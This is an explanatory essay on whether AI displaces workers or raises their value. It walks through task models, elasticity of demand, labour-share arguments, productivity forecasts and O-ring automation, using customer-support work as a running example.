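# AI, Job Loss and Poverty: The Economic Evidence on Whether AI Replaces Workers or Makes Them More Valuable

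## What is being asked, and the terms it is asked in

The effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on jobs and living standards is a subject of labour economics, the study of how people find work and what it pays. Economists have studied the same effects of mechanical looms, tractors and office computers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that with those earlier technologies, people's general ability to do other things kept them in work and their pay rising. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or speech in answer to a request in ordinary language, has reopened the question because it can do office work that programmers could not reduce to explicit rules. People fear that it could take over so much work that many end up poor.

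That fear joins four claims end to end:

1. AI takes over tasks that people now do for pay.
2. Total demand for human labour falls, instead of moving to other tasks, other industries or new kinds of work.
3. Wages fall, or fewer people have work, or both.
4. The households that lose pay find no other income and can no longer meet basic needs.

Each link can fail even when the ones before it hold. AI may take over half the tasks in an office, but lower prices may lead customers to order so much more that the office keeps all its staff. Demand for labour may fall with little effect on workers if many of them were about to retire anyway. And a worker who does lose her job may live on a partner's salary, savings or unemployment benefit until she finds another. So evidence for one link is weak evidence for the next. A test in which an AI model completes a lawyer's assignment is evidence about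 whether AI can take over tasks, but it is almost no evidence about lawyers' pay. Unemployment figures are evidence about employment, but they don't show whether the unemployed can pay their rent.

### One occupation, many tasks

The example throughout is a customer-support agent, because AI reached this work early and researchers have watched it closely. A *task* is one piece of work, and a *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists fifteen tasks for a customer service representative, including answering questions about products, keeping records of complaints, working out charges, refunding money, checking whether an insurance policy covers a loss, selling extra services and passing unresolved grievances to another department. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* profile gives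 2.98 million jobs in 2022 and median pay of $19.08 an hour in May 2023, with a projected decline of 5% in jobs over the decade to 2032.

*Exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually rate tasks on lists like O*NET's and then combine the ratings for each occupation. In their research review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) stress that these scores capture what is technically feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether firms adopt the technology. They report a measure by which 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. They consider it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for the people in those jobs.

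*Displacement* is the loss of work, or of job openings, because a machine now does the work. One example is a support agent who is laid off after her employer installs a chatbot. Another, possibly more common so far, is a school-leaver who would have got a support job that the firm never advertised. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a US payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations more exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring, not from people leaving or losing jobs. They present this as a descriptive finding and do not claim that AI caused all of the gap.

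Technology also creates *new tasks*, work that did not exist before and that employers hire people to do. A company that completely automated its support desk might still pay analysts to search the chatbot's transcripts for ideas about improving the product. A *bottleneck task* is one whose slow or poor performance holds back everything that depends on it. A chatbot may draft a reply in a second, but if a person must approve every refund, refunds go out only as fast as that person approves them. This is why some economists hope bottlenecks will protect workers.

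*Full automation* means that AI and machines can do every kind of work that people do. This is a much stronger condition than the automation of one occupation. If AI replaces all customer support agents, they can still look for work in shops, clinics or warehouses. Under full automation, machines can do those jobs too, and whether anyone would still pay a former agent to work depends partly on the supply and cost of *compute*, the computing power used to run AI systems.

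### When cheaper AI raises or lowers demand for a worker

AI is a *substitute* for a worker when cheaper or better AI lowers demand for that worker's labour, and a *complement* when it raises that demand. Demand for a worker's labour doesn't always rise when AI helps the worker get more done.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents as a software firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Does the firm then need more agents or fewer? That depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose the wage stays the same, the tool costs nothing and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients. The cost of resolving an issue falls by a factor of 1.15. If the elasticity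 is a constant ε, the number of issues that clients pay to have resolved rises by a factor of 1.15 to the power ε. Each hour of work now covers 1.15 times as many issues, so the hours the firm needs change by

1.15^ε ÷ 1.15 = 1.15^(ε − 1).

Hours fall by about 7% if the elasticity is 0.5, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and rise by 15% if it is 2. The tool and the gain in output per hour are the same in all three cases, but customers respond differently to the lower price.

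*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example from the low end of the labor market in which four checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, but employment falls because shoppers do not buy many more groceries when checkout costs less to run.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily one input or task can replace another when relative prices change. The two are hard to swap if the value is below 1 and easy to swap if it is above 1. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast self-checkout machines, which readily replace cashiers, with autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable rather than replacing them. On a support desk, a chatbot and a person are nearly interchangeable for a password reset, but in a disputed insurance claim the software may summarise the file in seconds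 and still leave a person to settle the matter. Economists disagree about the value for the economy as a whole, with estimates for all machines against all labour falling on both sides of 1. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that one could in any case learn little about AI and a particular occupation from an economy-wide figure.

The same AI tool can be a complement for an experienced customer service agent and a substitute for a beginner. A beginner has mostly *codified knowledge*, the kind contained in manuals and scripts, which an AI assistant already has. An agent with ten years' experience has *tacit knowledge*, learned from practice, such as how to recognise a fault that no manual describes or tell when a furious customer needs a phone call. If the assistant handles the scripted cases, the firm needs fewer beginners. The experienced agent handles the unusual cases and checks the assistant's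 work, so her time becomes worth more to the firm.

US payroll records are consistent with this account. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal chart the employment of customer service representatives by age in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The youngest group has shrunk since late 2022, while older groups have held steady or grown. They warn that higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work may explain part of the drop, especially early on.

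At first, the experiments seem to show the opposite. At the software firm, novices gained most, resolving about 30% more issues per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months'. The most skilled agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned support agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba to receive an AI assistant and found a stronger version of the same pattern. Weaker agents improved, while customers of the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings and came back more often within three days with the same problem.

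But a tool can make up for a worker's inexperience without replacing the worker. Once beginners perform like veterans, a firm may want more of them because they cost less, or it may conclude that the assistant, with some further development, could do the work without them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond raise both possibilities but could not determine which is right, because they could not observe wages or the firm's total demand for labour. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how AI affects output per hour, but poor evidence about which workers it replaces. Payroll records show changes in the number of jobs but cannot isolate their cause.

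### Wages, employment and the share that goes to workers

Weaker demand for labour can lower pay, employment or both, and the two do not always move together. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two groups of US clerks who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers took the simpler part of the bookkeepers' work, leaving a harder job that fewer people could do, but took the more skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, leaving a job open to almost anyone.

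The inventory clerks show how a country can have low unemployment while *real wages* (wages measured by what they can buy) fall. If every support agent who loses her job to a chatbot finds warehouse work at two-thirds of the pay, the unemployment rate and the number of people in work hardly change, so neither reflects the lost pay. We therefore can't conclude much from the current US unemployment rate alone.

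The *labour share* is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. It can fall even when real wages rise. Suppose workers receive 60 of a country's income of 100, and AI then raises the total to 150 without changing the number of workers. If workers now receive 75, their share has fallen from 60% to 50%, but their average pay buys a quarter more. If they receive 45, their share has fallen to 30% and their average pay buys a quarter less. In the second case, the extra income helps them only if some of it reaches them through taxes and government benefits or through owning capital.

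Neither outcome is unusual in economic theory. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise while the labour share falls under a range of assumptions, because output grows faster than pay. When the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall even though output per worker still rises. A falling labour share alone is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer.

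### Losing work and being poor

*Deprivation*, as distinct from displacement, means that a household has too little income or support to meet basic needs such as food, housing and medical care. The term describes households rather than individual workers, and most households have more than one possible source of support. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a household's income as the sum of pay from work, the return on its wealth, and government transfers. Automation can cut pay and raise the return on wealth at the same time, so a low-skilled household with substantial savings is partly protected when its wages fall, though support agents rarely have such savings.

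Displacement and deprivation can therefore occur separately. A worker who loses her job but has a working spouse, a paid-off house and six months of unemployment benefits is displaced but may never come close to deprivation. Another worker who keeps her job may have to choose between rent and medicine if her firm cuts her hours and freezes her pay while rents rise.

The duration and spread of hardship matter as much as its depth. Deprivation can be *temporary*, as when a call-centre agent runs out of savings two months before she finds a new job. It can be *confined to a group*, as when older agents in a town whose main employer was a call centre never regain their former pay while the rest of the country prospers. Or it can be *general*, with wages in most occupations too low to live on and no other income to make up the difference. Better unemployment insurance may be enough to address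 temporary deprivation. General deprivation would mean that most people could no longer support themselves by working, so their living standards would depend on who owns the machines and what governments tax and pay out. "Mass poverty" would require general deprivation, or deprivation confined to a very large group.

Poverty has two common measures. *Absolute poverty* means having an income below the cost of a fixed basket of goods. *Relative poverty* means having an income below some fraction of the average or median standard of living in the same country. Most developing countries use absolute measures, while most analyses of rich countries use relative ones, according to the OECD paper *On the relevance of relative poverty for developing countries*.

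The choice between an absolute and a relative poverty line matters because AI may make a country richer and more unequal. If the relative line is half the median income, a country with a median of $60,000 has a line of $30,000, and a household with $35,000 is above it. If AI raises the median to $80,000, the line rises to $40,000, and the household counts as poor although its income has not changed. If every income in the country halved instead, the relative poverty rate would stay the same, but many more people would be unable to buy enough food.

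The question is whether people can meet their basic needs, so it concerns absolute poverty. The right absolute line depends on where a person lives. The international poverty line, $3 a day since June 2025, reflects what food, clothing and shelter cost in low-income countries (World Bank, 2025). A laid-off agent in Ohio could be homeless and still be above it. Our World in Data reports that national lines run from as little as $1.50 a day in the poorest countries to $30 or $40 in the richest. Part of this gap exists because basic needs are defined more broadly in richer countries. There, the World Bank includes a healthy diet, sanitation, electricity, an internet connection and education, and it still treats the resulting higher line as absolute. An agent in a rich country is therefore deprived if she cannot afford what a person needs to live there, whether or not she has fallen behind the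 owners of AI companies.

Most of the public argument is about the earlier links in the chain. Tawil sorts the leading views into three camps. The *alarmed* expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The *patient* expect it to displace some work and complement other work gradually, over several decades or longer. The *excited* expect it to create more opportunities for human labour than it eliminates. The camps disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and spread through firms, and about how many new jobs will follow and how quickly. They disagree less about customer support, where even many of the patient expect the number of agents to fall significantly within fifteen years.

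## How automating some tasks can raise or lower wages

Economists studying how AI will affect pay mostly start from the *task model*, which Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale developed in a series of papers from 2018 on, building on Joseph Zeira's work in the 1990s. In this model, making anything requires a list of tasks, and firms give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of a smartphone, which requires designing the phone, making the chip and screen, assembling the parts, tracking stock, advertising, shipping and selling. Robots may take over the assembly while people keep the design.

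In older models, new technology made machines, or some group of workers, better at everything they did. Better machines raised every group's real wage in those models, so economists could not use the models to study automation that leaves some workers poorer. In the task model, automation moves a task from people to machines, which can raise or lower wages.

### The simplest version

Suppose an economy has a great many equally important tasks. Machines do a share G of them and people do the rest. If firms spread their capital K evenly over the machines' tasks, each of those tasks gets K/G. Each of the remaining tasks gets L/(1 − G) of the available labour L. Measure capital so that one unit of it gets as much of a task done as one unit of labour. If total output Y is the geometric average of the amounts done of all the tasks, which amounts to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of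 exactly 1, then

Y = (K/G)^G × (L/(1 − G))^(1 − G).

When firms compete for workers, the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour adds. Here that is (1 − G)Y/L, where G is the share of tasks that are automated, Y is total output and L is the amount of labour. Multiplying the wage by L and dividing by Y gives labour's share of income, 1 − G, which equals the share of tasks that workers do.

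Now let AI take over another tenth of all tasks, so that G rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and set L at 1.

| Capital (K) | Share of tasks done by machines (G) | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.92 | 60% | 2.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6.32 | 50% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.04 | 60% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.46 | 50% | 1.73 |

Automation affects the wage in two ways. The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks, which cuts workers' share of output from 60% to 50% and by itself would lower the wage by a sixth. The *productivity effect* is the growth in output, because machines do the automated tasks more cheaply and people can concentrate on the tasks they still have. Output has to grow by more than 20% to make up for the smaller share. It grows by 28% with 10 units of capital, so the wage rises, but by only 14% with 3 units, so the wage falls. The wage rises only if the capital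 stock is above about 5.1 units.

Scarce capital is bad for workers here because firms must spread the same few machines over more tasks. Renting a machine then costs 42% more, and the owners of machines collect the gain. If the higher rent leads investors to add machines until the rent returns to its original level, capital doubles to about 6.1 and the wage reaches 2.47, well above the original 1.83. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that automation raises the *average* wage if firms can always get more capital at the same cost, markets are competitive, and returns to scale are constant (doubling all the inputs doubles the output). The wage falls in the table because the first of these conditions doesn't hold there. For AI, the effect depends partly on how quickly firms can add computing power, and a few years of scarce chips and electricity might look more like the 3-unit case than the long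 run would.

The formula also distinguishes between AI taking over new tasks and AI improving at tasks it already does. If machines become a third better at their existing tasks, the effect is the same as raising K from 3 to 4 with G held at 0.5, and the wage rises from 1.73 to 2.00. Nobody loses a task, and the people doing the other tasks gain from the extra output. A new AI model will often bring both kinds of progress at once. At a support desk, it may get better at password resets, which it already handled, and also start settling refund disputes, which human agents used to do.

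### New tasks

Automation can only raise G, but new tasks lower it. Radiography created the radiologist's job, and smartphones with GPS created work for delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues call the resulting gain in demand for labour the *reinstatement effect*. Firms take up a new task only if it adds to output, so workers get a larger share of an economy that is at least as large. In the 3-unit economy, if new tasks bring the workers' share back from 50% to 60% and output stays at 3.46, the wage is 2.08, higher than before the automation began.

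Acemoglu and colleagues compare 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and country of birth, between 1980 and 2016. A group that gained 10% more tasks through new kinds of work saw its wages rise by 8.5% relative to other groups and its hours by 26%. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its relative wages fall by 12% and its hours per person by 8.2%. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the changes in relative wages. These comparisons leave out whatever all workers gained from higher productivity, so a relative loss of 12% does not show that a group's pay fell in absolute terms.

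The model doesn't guarantee that new tasks will arrive in time or that people will do them. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that firms prefer workers for the new tasks. They leave out new tasks that machines do from the start, because such tasks mattered less for wages in the past. That simplification may no longer be safe with AI that learns quickly. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks where the new tasks for people will come from and thinks nobody knows yet.

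### So-so automation

With only one kind of worker, all wages rise or fall together, but the full model has many groups with different skills. If a group's members cannot move into other groups' tasks, and tasks are as easy to swap as in the formula above, the group's wage changes by roughly the growth in total output minus the share of its tasks it has lost. For example, if a group loses 10% of its tasks while output grows by 3%, its wage falls by about 7%.

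Most workers can move to other kinds of work to some extent. Support agents who lose their jobs apply to warehouses and shops, which reduces the agents' losses but holds down pay there. Because of these *ripple effects*, as Acemoglu and colleagues call them, automating middle-paid office work can lower the wages of cleaners and shop assistants whose own tasks have not been automated.

In this model a group's real wage falls only if automation is concentrated on that group, its members cannot easily compete for other work, and the machines save little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that saves little money *so-so*. The machine is just cheap enough to replace the worker in a task, but the firm's costs barely change, so there is little extra output to raise demand for labour elsewhere.

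Suppose support staff earn 5% of national income and lose a tenth of their tasks to a chatbot. If the chatbot does those tasks at 40% lower cost, the economy's productivity rises by about 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.2%. If it saves only 2%, productivity rises by 0.01%, though the staff lose the same tasks. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, adds that the savings are larger when the skills the machine replaces are scarce, and smaller when many people can do the work well.

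A mediocre chatbot can therefore harm the staff it replaces more than an excellent one would. Acemoglu and colleagues derive this result for small changes. They also assume that every group of workers always keeps some tasks that no machine or other group can do, so the result can't predict what would happen in an economy where machines can do everything.

### When automation goes after well-paid work

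Firms automate to save on wages, and those wages can be higher than the work is worth to the rest of the economy. Economists call this excess a *rent*, meaning pay above what the same worker could earn elsewhere. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer that pays extra to keep its staff motivated. Higher pay for dangerous work or rare skills is not a rent.

Suppose a firm pays a worker $25 an hour when her next-best job would pay $18.50. If the firm replaces her with an AI service that does the same work for $22 an hour, it saves $3 an hour, but she loses $6.50. The economy loses the difference, $3.50, because it spends $22 worth of resources to free an hour of labour worth $18.50 in its next use. If her pay had been $18.50 to begin with, the firm would have kept her.

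In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) add rents, the pay workers earn above what they could get elsewhere, to the task model and look for evidence of lost rents in US data from 1980 to 2016. They find that the jobs workers lost to automation had paid about 35% more than those workers' alternatives. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's pay. The paper estimates that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of that 52%.

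They also estimate that cost savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over those 36 years, but that the loss of high-rent work cancelled between 60% and 90% of the gain. If so, a good deal of past automation did little for the country's productivity even when it was profitable for the firm. The estimate assumes that rents are fixed. Where a union and an employer bargain over jobs as well as pay, they might agree on a lower wage that keeps the agent in her job, which would avoid the productivity loss. The data also end well before generative AI, and much of the automation they cover is industrial robots and office software.

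### What customers do when the price falls

Extra output in the economy as a whole creates extra income that somebody will spend, but the customers of a single trade may not want much more of what it makes. Suppose AI halves both the labour needed for each unit of a product and its price. By the support-desk formula, employment in the trade then changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.5, the trade sells 2.83 times as many units and employment grows by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it sells only 41% more units and employment falls by about 29%.

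This calculation is optimistic because the price halves only if labour is the whole cost and competition forces firms to pass on all the savings. If wages are half the cost and the rest stays the same, the price falls by a quarter. Customers with an elasticity of 1.5 then buy 54% more, which isn't enough to stop employment falling by 23%. The elasticity would have to exceed about 2.4 for the trade to add jobs. So in a trade with large costs for materials, buildings or software, workers benefit only if demand is very sensitive to price.

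When demand is weak, customers spend less on the product (29% less in the case with an elasticity of 0.5) and can buy other things with the savings. This creates demand for labour if people make those things, but the trade's former workers gain from it only if they can get the jobs.

Tools that help workers without replacing them can also lower their real wages. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can happen when a tool makes a group better at its existing tasks and demand for those tasks is inelastic, because the price of the work falls faster than the quantity rises. The gains go to everyone who buys the work. New tasks don't have this problem, since workers spread their hours over more kinds of work instead of producing more of the same thing. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to the reassuring use of "augmenting" for any technology that works alongside people.

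Restrepo reports that firms that automate usually increase both sales and employment relative to their competitors. The task model predicts this, because a firm with lower costs wins customers from its rivals. Economists therefore cannot infer from these gains that employment will rise in the industry as a whole.

### Falling labour share, rising wages

In one case in the table, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 50% while their pay goes up. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is the normal case in rich countries today.

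They start from a theorem about the labour share at which wages are highest. The wage is the labour share times output per worker. Raising the labour share gives workers a larger fraction of output, but it also changes how much each worker produces, because people then do tasks that machines could do. With constant returns to scale, output per worker depends only on capital per worker and the labour share, so the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. Under a further condition on the curvature of output, there is only one such share, and it lies strictly between 0 and 1.

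In the simple formula, wages peak at a labour share of about 62% when capital per worker is 3, and about 46% when it is 10. This explains the table, because a fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% moves the capital-rich economy towards its peak and the capital-poor economy further from its own.

Autor and Kausik estimate which side of the peak real countries are on by fitting a standard production function to data on output, capital, hours and labour shares. The data cover 1954 to 2019 for the United States, and 1995 to about 2021 for Japan, the United Kingdom and nine European Union countries. By their estimate, every one of the twelve had a labour share above the level that maximises wages. The estimated effect on wages was largest for Denmark and smallest for Italy. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with an average wage about 2.4% higher.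 They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth over the period, and that rising productivity and more capital per worker accounted for most of the rest. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

The theorem is valid under its stated assumptions, which include competitive markets. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with the labour share if it falls because firms gain market power or take rents that workers used to receive. Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence suggests that some US automation shifted rents in this way. The theorem also applies only to average wages, which can rise while pay falls in particular industries. Since few people own much capital, a lower labour share still means more inequality of income and wealth.

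I would put less weight on the twelve-country estimates. Autor and Kausik calculated the effect from a fitted curve; they did not observe wages rising after a fall in the labour share. Their calculation uses the logarithm of capital per hour, whose value depends on the unit of capital. They count capital in dollars or euros. With the same fitted US parameters, counting it in thousands of dollars would reverse the sign of the effect. Choosing a unit amounts to assuming how much of a worker's task a given amount of machinery can do. The simple formula also depends on the unit, which is why its unit of capital had to be defined by the work it does. Whether automating the next task will raise wages depends on how good the machine is at that task, and national totals contain little information about that.

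### How large the effect might be

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gives the best-known cautious estimate for the whole economy. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting by which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects times the average cost saving there. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs for the next ten years. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, automating them is profitable in 23% of cases, the average saving is 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of the value of the work:

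0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066.

That is a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.07% a year. With the extra investment that AI would attract, he expects GDP to be 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years.

Other economists use similar formulas and get very different answers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the exposed share at 60%, the profitable share at 50% and the saving at 40%, which gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts newer experimental results into Acemoglu's framework. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the leading AI models cut the time a task took by 8%. Projecting that progress forward gives a gain of 19.9% over a decade.

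*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Acemoglu for excluding gains from better science, which he left out because they might not arrive within ten years. If many of them come in years ten to fifteen, the post argued, his figure is literally defensible but misleading.

In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu still expected AI to replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He cited several studies that found no marked rise in productivity at firms that had adopted AI, and noted that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. His 27% saving now looks low for tasks that AI does well. The bolder forecasts are less well supported on the share of exposed tasks that firms will find worth automating, because experiments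 that give people a finished tool don't test that.

A small productivity gain may not help workers, because although it limits the number of tasks they lose, it leaves little extra output to make up for the loss. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, models a much larger change, in which AI takes over much of the cognitive work in the United States by 2030. In its extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that these changes nearly cancel out. Because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. That total includes both the people who kept their jobs and those who had to look for new ones.

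These forecasts stop after six or ten years, and the balance between displacement and productivity may shift later. *Data-Driven Automation* by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) models an economy in which workers, by doing their tasks, produce the data that AI needs to learn them. If tasks are hard to swap for one another, people increasingly do the work that AI has not yet mastered, which generates the missing data. Wages rise at first and then level off, because the loss of further tasks offsets each gain from better machines. If tasks are easy enough to swap, and extra data from one task doesn't help AI with others, firms concentrate their machines on the work that AI already does well, so automation stays partial and wages keep rising.

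## The case that AI makes human work more valuable

At an event in May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the last tenth could grow to fill the working day, with each worker producing far more. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, applies the idea to a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. She may have more time to understand her client and try out a strategy, and the better, cheaper service may bring in more clients. Alternatively, there may be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers. Economists have several reasons to expect the first outcome, most of which concern how tasks depend on one another.

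### Tasks that multiply

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one bad step among many can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor's later version of the idea, which is that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable.

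*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a single job. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, and her output is the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over a task, it performs that task at some fixed quality, and she spreads the freed time over her remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism.

Take a job with four tasks and one unit of time, split evenly, and let the quality of each task equal the time she spends on it. Each task then has a quality of 0.25, and output is

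0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0039.

If a machine of quality q takes over one task, she has a third of her time for each of the others, and output is

q × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037q.

Output with the machine equals the old output when q is about 0.11. So the firm can install a machine less than half as good at the task as the worker was without losing output. If the machine matches her 0.25, output is 2.37 times the old level.

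This is why adding up the exposed tasks can mislead. Exposure indices usually count a quarter of a job as at risk if AI can do one task in four. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that this assumes the tasks are separable, meaning that automating one has no effect on how well people do the rest. In the example, the worker's three remaining tasks are all still essential and she does each of them better, so the firm has good reason to employ her for the whole day. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

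Some earlier evidence supports the mechanism. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) used job adverts to study firms that adopted information technology, and found that the technology raised the returns to skill on the tasks left to people. They also argue that this effect widens pay gaps between firms. Their evidence predates the spread of generative AI, and firms that invest heavily in technology may differ from others in ways that also raise pay.

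But higher output per worker can also eliminate jobs. If the extra output is more units of the same service rather than a better one, the firm could match its old output with 42% of its staff, a much larger cut than the quarter the index would suggest. Whether the firm cuts jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, as it did at the support desk. The O-ring model is therefore better evidence about the value of the remaining workers than about how many will remain.

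### The last task

These effects give little protection to jobs with few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. A self-driving car takes over nearly everything an Uber driver does. Imas worries for the same reason about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks, although exposure indices rank truck drivers as much less exposed to AI than management consultants.

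He also argues that firms will try hardest to automate the last remaining task in a job. Suppose automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ her. If it is her only remaining task, the firm saves her whole salary.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt machines in batches even when the machines improve smoothly. In the four-task job, suppose the worker's original output sells for $100 a day, the price stays the same however much she makes, and each machine has a quality of 0.25 and costs $140 a day to run. One machine raises sales to $237, which leaves $97 after its cost, less than the original $100. Two machines raise sales to $400, which leaves $120 after their cost. So as machines gradually improve, the firm can go from automating none of the job to automating half of it at once.

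The example also shows what happens to the worker as machines improve. Suppose machines now cost nothing and do three of her four tasks, so she spends all her time on the fourth and does it at quality 1. The firm could instead give that task to a machine too. The table gives all values as multiples of her original output.

| Machine quality | Output with her on the last task | Output with machines on all four | What she adds |
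|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 187 | 168 | 19 |
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Better machines at first make the worker more valuable, because her contribution is multiplied by theirs. Once machine quality passes 0.75, further improvements make her less valuable, and when the machines do the work as well as she does with her full attention, she adds nothing. Gans argues more generally that wages become hard to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution and the firm's alternative to her improve together.

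The value she adds is also only an upper limit on her pay. If hundreds of applicants could do the last task as well as she does, competition among them holds the wage near what they could earn elsewhere. The gain then goes to the employer, or to customers if rival firms have the same machines and cut their prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that firms tend to automate the tasks that pay workers most above what they could earn elsewhere makes this more worrying, because those tasks gave workers their good wages. Gans notes that AI sometimes lengthens the working day or makes it more intense while recorded pay stays the same, so payroll records would miss some of the harm to workers.

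### Machines that take several steps at once

AI may take over even a task that a person does better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) break a job into an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have an AI do it and check the result, or let the AI's result pass unchecked to the next step. A run of AI steps with one human check at the end is a *chain*. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps, and she checks only the draft.

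She repeats the attempt until the AI gets every step right, so her expected time on a chain is the time for one request and check divided by the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a request and check take 10 minutes, and the AI has a 90% chance of getting the analysis right and a 90% chance of getting the report right, her expected time is 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or 12.3 minutes.

She can fetch the data herself in 8 minutes. The AI succeeds 80% of the time, and if each attempt takes her 8 minutes to request and check, using it for this step alone takes 10 minutes on average, so she would do better to fetch the data herself. But if the AI fetches the data as part of the chain, her expected time for all three steps is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 15.4 minutes. Adding the step to the chain adds only about 3 minutes, compared with 8 by hand, so she gives it to the AI even though she is better at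 it.

This weakens the reassurance that the O-ring model offers, since a human bottleneck can disappear because of where it sits in the workflow. A firm might then hire one person, possibly with less skill, to supervise work that several specialists used to do. Small improvements in AI may change nothing for a while and then make it worthwhile to reorganize jobs entirely. But work is harder for AI to take over when the steps it does well are scattered among steps done by people. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where research, slides and examples come in one block, with tutoring, where these tasks come up during a conversation with the student.

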